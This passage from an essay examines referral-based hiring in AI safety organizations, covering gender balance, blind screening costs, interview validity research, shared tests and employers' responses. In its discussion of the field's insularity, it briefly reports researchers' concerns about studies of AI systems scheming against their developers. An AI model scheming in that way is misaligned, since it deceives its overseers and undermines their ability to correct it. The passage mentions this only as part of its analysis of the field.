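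The designer found more extreme cases. One AI safety organization listed two women among 31 technical employees, and another listed two among 12 fellows. If employers hired at random from a workforce that was 22% women, a group of 12 would include two or fewer women about half the time, but a group of 31 would do so only about 2% of the time. Chance could therefore easily explain the second list but probably doesn't explain the first. Still, the designer picked out the first organization after a rejection, and in a field with many organizations a few will look unusual. Referrals are also only one possible cause.

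The calculations so far assume that everyone's referrals carry equal weight, which is unlikely. A director's recommendation probably counts for more than a new employee's, and CIO Dive reports that in AI the gap between men and women is widest among leaders. If nine in ten of the people whose referrals count are men, the designer's original assumption gives a referred pool that is 70% male, which would leave the movement's gender balance unchanged.

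Gender is the easiest characteristic to count, but people may also recommend others of their own age, class or education. In the EA survey, almost 30% of respondents had attended a university ranked in the world's top 25. Senior staff in the first interview study described people in the field as young and demographically similar. One said that colleagues in AI safety were on average much younger than those in any other sector they had worked in.

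### Missed talent and missed errors

Some good candidates will go without jobs however employers hire. One hiring manager in the second interview study routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance, so if there is one vacancy, at least 19 of them will be turned down. The field loses if the employer chooses a worse candidate, or if those turned down give up on AI safety altogether. Seven of the 18 professionals in that study said they had reached a point where continuing to try no longer felt sustainable.

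Open selection also misses strong candidates. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what the programme knew about applicants with how mentors later rated them. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. These figures cover only people who got in, so the data might do better at separating strong applicants from very weak ones. But even with an open call and detailed scoring, MATS finds it hard to predict which plausible applicants will do best. Some rejections that look like exclusion to outsiders will therefore be ordinary selection errors.

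The first interview study gives a more specific example of how narrow hiring can hurt an organization. At one organization, people without an operations background ran operations and made decisions as researchers would, and the organization had to correct the results and pay for extra training. An experienced outsider might have avoided these problems, but the example comes from a single account.

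Transformer is more concerned with intellectual mistakes. Its article describes a field in which funders and researchers live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, and in which friends, partners and colleagues overlap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, hired former staff of 80,000 Hours and of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. In such a small circle, the article argues, people may mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

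The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks work internally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the views of associated grantmakers and leaders at the AI company Anthropic. Academic researchers in language processing complained that newcomers ignored the existing literature and reinvented its methods. Transformer also quotes researchers who studied claims that AI systems scheme against their developers. They pointed out that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers, and feared a repeat of the 1970s research on ape language, in which enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted more rigorous tests.

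These examples show that outsiders and some insiders see a problem, but not that the field is wrong about interpretability or scheming. Hendrycks leads a prominent AI safety organization, so at least some people at the centre of the field disagree openly. Google DeepMind cut back some of its interpretability work in late 2025, which suggests that a popular idea can lose support.

There is better evidence that close ties suppress smaller criticisms. One candidate in the second interview study held back feedback about an organization's hiring process because the organization might serve as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers. Few people can give a calibrated reference, so a candidate who needs one has good reason not to annoy them.

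### How much of this comes from hiring

Most of the ties that Transformer describes would remain even if every AI safety organization advertised all its jobs. Organizations would still cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and depend on a small group of donors. Few people worked on AI safety for most of a decade, so many of today's senior staff were bound to know each other. Colleagues also become friends after they are hired, so a dense network can result from working together as well as help people find work. Academics have similar ties, and the article notes that couples look for two university posts in the same place often enough that the problem has its own name.

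Open calls also tend to reach people who already have connections to the field. The organizers of a summer fellowship on existential risk tried hard to publicize it, yet applicants most often heard about it through personal connections and EA community sources. The field's makeup also depends on which subjects people choose to study. Among applicants to two earlier MATS rounds, interest in mechanistic interpretability was the most male-dominated and interest in governance the most female-dominated, possibly because different university subjects and professions feed into each.

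An open process can even select directly for agreement. MATS asks applicants to rank the risks from AI and compares their answers with a reference ranking. In the summer 2026 round, MATS found that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth whose answers were closest to the reference, compared with 3.8% in the fifth whose answers were furthest from it. Applicants who know the arguments well may give similar answers, and MATS treats the question as a check that people want to work on AI safety for the right reasons. But a programme that takes people who share its view of the risks will have fewer people who might challenge that view, whether or not it uses referrals.

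Hiring through contacts probably adds to these other causes most where employers use it most, among generalists and senior staff.

### Whether growth will correct it

A commenter on Marais's post called the situation a "circular problem". The commenter argued that EA organizations mostly hire graduates of elite universities and people from other EA organizations. In the commenter's view, few of these hires can see that recruiting experienced outsiders requires a different approach, let alone carry it out.

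If men and women each refer men at a fixed rate, the male share of a group hired through referrals settles at some level. But people can only refer those they know, so the rates may change as the group does. In Malawi, men referred men 15 percentage points more often than men's share of applicants, and women referred men 5 points less often. If the same gaps held in a group that was 70% male, the referred pool would be 79% male, and each further round would be more male than the last. Open hiring would limit the increase. If half of all hires came from an open pool that was 67% male, the male share of new hires would settle at about 78%.

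On an optimistic view, the field will depend less on its founders' acquaintances as it grows, because an employer who can find one operations manager through a friend of a friend will not find ten that way. The EA Forum critic of 2022 expected connections to become less useful as the movement grew, but thought the movement might instead split into smaller groups, each with its own ties.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that over four cohorts, completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 and women's share of those who gave their gender rose from 24% to 31%. Successful applicants from these more varied pools will eventually make their own referrals. The EA survey is less encouraging, because the share of men was about the same in 2024 as in 2018, though the share of respondents who identify as white fell from 83% to 75%.

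The number of jobs matters more here than the number of applicants. If organizations create vacancies faster than their staff can think of people to fill them, they will have to hire strangers. A recommendation from a trusted colleague becomes more attractive when applications grow faster than vacancies. MATS had about 120 places for its 2,210 applicants in summer 2026. Some professionals who could not get in have started organizations of their own. In the second interview study, five people had turned to independent projects, and three more were considering it. These organizations may hire from networks that the established ones don't share, if they can find funding.

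## Proposals to widen and structure hiring, and how organizations have responded

Most critics of referral-based hiring propose smaller changes than founding new organizations. Some want employers to look for candidates in more places. Others want them to choose differently among applicants, or to make it easier for newcomers to get a recommendation that employers trust.

### Finding candidates outside the network

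The simplest proposal is to advertise more widely. The EA Forum critic of 2022 asked hiring managers to post jobs in more places and to be less dismissive of applicants from outside the movement. *Perhaps the highest leverage meta-skill*, a guide to hiring for EA organizations, also recommends advertising jobs liberally. One commenter on the critic's post thought this was not worth a higher risk of bad hires, because people in the movement share useful ways of thinking. The critic replied that about half of the similarity employers notice is shared jargon.

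Advertising widely helps only if suitable candidates can recognize the job from the listing. Four professionals in the second interview study said organizations used terms with no equivalent in other industries, so specialists had trouble finding or understanding the listings. Five described listings that combined several distinct jobs because the employer had simply collected its unmet needs.

Employers could also choose better places to advertise. In the first interview study, the respondent with the most direct hiring experience said the best sign of a good operations candidate was previous work at a non-profit, where staff are used to funding cycles and compliance rules. An employer who agrees could start with ordinary charity job boards.

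Ball, the job seeker who had applied for about 25 roles, wanted employers to use shared candidate lists. High Impact Professionals (HIP), which helps experienced people move into this kind of work, keeps a directory of such candidates. Ball suggested that an employer filling a mid-level communications job take 10 to 15 names from the directory, interview a handful and make an offer. In the comments on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a hiring manager named Peter replied that an employer can't sort such a list without further screening. He considered the directory a valuable supplement to open rounds, but not a replacement.

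Direct outreach can reach people who were not looking for AI safety jobs. On 22 May 2026 Jen, a former Google employee who organizes for EA in San Francisco, published a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn. In *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, Jen reports that 27 people booked calls within 24 hours. BlueDot paid to run the post as an advertisement for 12 days, and LinkedIn displayed it about 118,000 times. Only about 11 of the 27 calls had taken place when Jen wrote up the results, because some people cancelled or didn't show up and others had booked later dates.

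Jen had expected to advise people who already understood the risks from AI, but many callers needed an introduction to the subject. Those who had worked in trust and safety, which handles harmful content on online platforms, assumed AI safety was an extension of their old jobs. Guides and job boards confused callers unless someone explained them. Jen thought five callers were promising enough to stay in touch with, and offered two of them regular coaching.

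By July, at least five people had applied to BlueDot's courses because of the post, one mid-career professional had won a place on a security residency, and an operations candidate had reached the late stages of interviews for a job. Jen reported no hires, but two months is a short time in this field, and Jen couldn't count everyone who applied somewhere after reading the post. Much of the practical help was introductions to headhunters and people already working in the field. The outreach gave strangers some useful contacts, but it doesn't show that they could have managed without any.

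### Judging the work before the person

The applicant in Rome, who suspected that living far from the movement's hubs was a disadvantage, proposed two-step blind screening. The employer would first remove names, locations, universities and references from applications and score everyone on a short task resembling the job. It would look at CVs and references only after choosing a shortlist, then continue its usual hiring process.

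The applicant estimated that blind screening would add three hours of work to a round with 100 applications, costing $300 at $100 an hour. The applicant also assumed a 1% chance per round of finding an overlooked person worth $200,000 more than the median hire. The expected benefit is therefore $2,000, almost seven times the cost. The applicant correctly calculated that, with a gain of $200,000, blind screening would stop being worthwhile if the chance fell below 0.15%. With a 1% chance, the gain would have to fall below $30,000, not the $45,000 the applicant gave.

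That slip matters less than the estimate of three hours. A commenter who had been through many partly blind processes and had graded anonymous work tests needed at least five minutes per test to feel even "semi-confident" in judging it. At that speed, marking 100 tests takes more than eight hours and costs about $830. At a 1% chance, the gain would have to be at least $83,000 to cover that cost, which is plausible for a senior job but less so for a junior one.

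The applicant also left out the other applicants' time. If 100 people each spend an hour on the task, and their time is worth $20 an hour, it costs $2,000 in total. This alone cancels the expected benefit, unless the employer would have set them a similar task anyway.

The commenter also thought that blind hiring would reject some exceptional candidates because they were bad at the particular skills tested. They expected this even with at least two blind stages, which every blind process they had seen used, starting with a quiz or task that someone could mark in a minute or two, followed by a much longer task. The employer gains nothing if blind screening is as likely to reject an outstanding person the usual process would have hired as to find one it would have missed. The commenter thought that blind hiring suited technical jobs better than operations, where a toxic colleague can do more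 damage and a brilliant one adds less. On balance they still favoured it, but without much confidence.

Blind screening may also change who applies. In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) ran a large online experiment in which participants played recruiters and candidates for a technical coding task. Candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the work applied more often when their résumés hid their gender and age. Real applicants have more to lose than participants in an experiment, but an employer might attract a wider range of people just by announcing that the first stage is blind.

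### What interviews and work tests predict

Besides blind screening, employers can structure hiring by giving all candidates the same questions or tasks and scoring them against fixed criteria, with names left visible. Psychologists judge such methods by their validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

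For decades most people relied on estimates that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998 of how well hiring methods predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that many of these were too high. Employers can measure performance only among people they have hired. If they hired those people for their high test scores, the scores fall in a narrow range, and their correlation with performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. However, about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had usually chosen by other means. Their scores varied more, but earlier reviewers had applied the same large adjustment.

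| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end of revised range | Expected percentile of the top scorer among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 74th |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 69th |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 61st |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 54th |

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list the old and revised estimates side by side in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column of the table shows what the revised estimates imply for an employer who hires the top scorer among ten applicants, assuming scores and performance are normally distributed. An employer who picked at random would on average get someone at the 50th percentile.

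Structured interviews have the highest validity on average, but it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so a poor structured interview may be no better than an ordinary unstructured one. Work tests have a lower average, but the low end of their range is slightly higher, which may appeal to a small organization that mainly wants to avoid a bad hire. Employers can also combine methods, and Sackett and colleagues reached a validity of 0.61 by combining six common predictors, including structured interviews.

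Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us?* (2024) describes another meta-analysis, covering over 30,000 people, in which interviews of all kinds explained 9% of the variation in job performance. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, which falls between the revised figures for structured and unstructured interviews.

Other psychologists dispute the revised ranking. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call it "flawed and misleading" because Sackett and colleagues adjusted some figures for a narrow range of scores but not others, so a difference between two methods might come from the adjustment. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, replied that most of these objections were unrelated to the principle their critics were attacking.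 In an earlier exchange, *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues had advised using such averages as a guide to which methods are likely to work, not as forecasts for a particular employer.

Despite the dispute, AI safety employers have a strong case for asking every candidate the same questions, because structured interviews beat unstructured ones in both the 1998 and the revised 2022 estimates. It is much less clear whether an interview or a work test is better, since their ranking reversed between the two.

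Work tests, even blind ones, may not make a staff more diverse. In data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, White candidates outscored Black candidates by an average of 0.67 standard deviations on work tests, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews.

The revised ranking also has no figure for references, so it can't show AI safety employers whether a structured interview predicts job performance better than a trusted colleague's recommendation.

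An average from other industries also applies only if employers design their tests competently. Eight people in the second interview study said experienced candidates had faced interviewers who were still learning how to assess operations, communications or management. Some interviewers relied heavily on AI-generated questions. One candidate's work test covered different skills from those in the job description.

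An employer can design a good test for a generalist even when the job leaves nothing to show in a portfolio. In *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, a manager and grantmaker describes having to assess a therapist for a grant with no experience of judging therapists. The manager asked the therapist to try something as close as possible to the actual work, and this went surprisingly well. An employer could similarly test a candidate whose main strength is calming a quarrelling team.

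### The cost of long processes

Structured hiring can take up a lot of applicants' time. One senior professional in the second interview study applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and work tests, then met a final interviewer who had not read them. Tests that require several days in person also exclude people who can't get a visa or take time off work.

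The two interviewers estimated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, only four of them by the successful candidate. An employer could cut the total to 650 hours by giving everyone a one-hour task and asking only the best 50 for three more hours, but a one-hour task will misjudge more people.

Employers spend a lot of time too. A manager writing in *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* typically spends 50 to 60 hours hiring one direct report, and expects colleagues together to spend about the same. At the Rome applicant's rate of $100 an hour, the combined time is worth $10,000 to $12,000 per hire. A technology professional in the second interview study said that large technology companies hire faster by making an offer to the first candidate who meets every criterion. Like hiring acquaintances, this makes most sense if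 many candidates are about equally good.

Some recruiters have tried to reduce the burden on applicants. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, recruiters from GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and other organizations answered job seekers' questions. One participant pointed out that about 40% of GiveWell's interview reviews on a public site were negative, and that reviewers often found EA hiring opaque. An Open Philanthropy recruiter said the organization was using one work test instead of two where feasible, giving clearer timelines and trying to offer more useful general feedback. A colleague defended the intensive process partly because it gives candidates time to understand the role and the team.

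Feedback takes less work if employers give it to groups. At least one organization has tried sending rejected applicants a summary of common problems at the stage they reached. Applicants can then learn what went wrong for most people, but not whether they had the same problems.

### Recommendations that travel

An applicant with no contacts may do well on a test and still lose to someone a trusted colleague recommends. MATS Research suggests that mentors give every fellow a structured evaluation at the end of a training programme, covering research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication, independence and other qualities. A fellow could then show the evaluation to any employer, including those who don't know the mentor personally.

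Academics already have something similar. A commenter on *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, an account of hiring at an EA organization, noted that a supervisor can keep a letter about a former student on file and send it to anyone who asks. But these letters tend to be glowing, and AI safety employers give them little weight. Employers could come to discount mentor evaluations too, since mentors generally want their fellows to find jobs. They would need to know how each mentor rates other fellows to tell whether an eight out of ten is high praise.

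A standard form also would not help people who have never had a mentor in the field. A manager in a government department could fill in the same form for a departing colleague, but an AI safety employer would not know that manager's standards. The form would therefore most benefit researchers who win fellowships, who already have the best route to a trusted reference.

### Shared tests and short contracts

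A common assessment would help people without mentors. One person in the second interview study suggested learning from the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject could take a single national assessment of whether they could write, analyse a problem, make recommendations and communicate well. Every federal agency recognized the result, and those who passed could spend two paid years finding out whether government work suited them.

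AI safety has no single employer that could run such a scheme, as the two interviewers acknowledge. Organizations would have to agree on what to test, but in the first interview study they disagreed about whether commitment or professional skill should come first. They could still share a test of writing and analysis and judge commitment separately.

A shared test saves applicants a lot of repeated work but makes each mistake more harmful. Suppose 70% of suitable applicants pass a test. If every employer relies on the same one, the other 30% are rejected by all of them. If three employers each set their own test with that pass rate and the results are independent, only about 3% fail all three. Employers who share a test would therefore need to allow retakes or keep another way to be hired.

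Short contracts let organizations test people on real work and pay them for it, whereas many newcomers volunteer. LeahC, a commenter on Gáspár's post who connects organizations to lobbyists with 20 to 40 years of experience, recommends hiring professionals for specific projects. If the arrangement works, the organization can keep them on, and if not, both sides can part amicably.

Some organizations told MATS Research that they wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as longer fellowships do but would produce less research. If even three months can be too short to identify independent researchers, a month may only be long enough to rule out people who clearly don't fit. Few people with a permanent job can take a month off to try another. Contracts also don't remove the need for connections if, as Gáspár describes, people get them by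 meeting employers at conferences, so organizations would have to advertise them too.

### What employers have said and done

Most respondents in the first interview study said they would like to bring outsiders into operations and programme roles, but their organizations mostly found people within the field. They recruited research managers from past fellowships and moved researchers into management. One researcher made the move more out of a sense of duty than because the job suited them.

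Kristoffersson had tried to hire beyond insiders, and his comments show that an employer can relax the demand for context. He did not say how many outsiders the group had hired or how they had done, so his comments do not show how well this works.

Other employers had tried open rounds and been disappointed. The manager who spends 50 to 60 hours on each hire had consistently failed to find strong candidates for leadership and recruiting jobs. In animal advocacy, a careers organization reported that employers had to repost 18% of about 380 high-impact jobs between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of other jobs. The organization considered how scarce the required skills were when deciding which jobs were high-impact, so some of the gap is unsurprising. Still, it shows that vacancies can be hard to fill even in a field with many applicants.

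Disappointing open rounds don't show that referrals find better people. The small research organization that filled its operations vacancy through a referral can't know whom an open round would have produced. Employers have moved furthest towards structured selection in operations hiring, where they rely on work tests even for candidates they find through friends and colleagues.

The UK AI Security Institute has less freedom to hire through contacts. It is part of a government department, and the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, with exceptions that include some temporary appointments and secondments. A friend can still tell a candidate about a vacancy, but outside the exceptions, people without contacts there must also be able to compete for it.

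Some organizations specialize in helping newcomers, including Successif and HIP, which support professionals who are changing careers. Gáspár warned that their places were limited, and Jen found that coaching organizations such as Successif had little spare capacity and specific entry criteria. Organizations that match candidates to jobs told the two interviewers that they were struggling to keep up with demand. About half of the jobs that one of them filled in a given year were related to operations. When a matchmaker suggests a candidate, the employer still gets a referral from someone it trusts, but the candidate doesn't need to have met anyone who works there.
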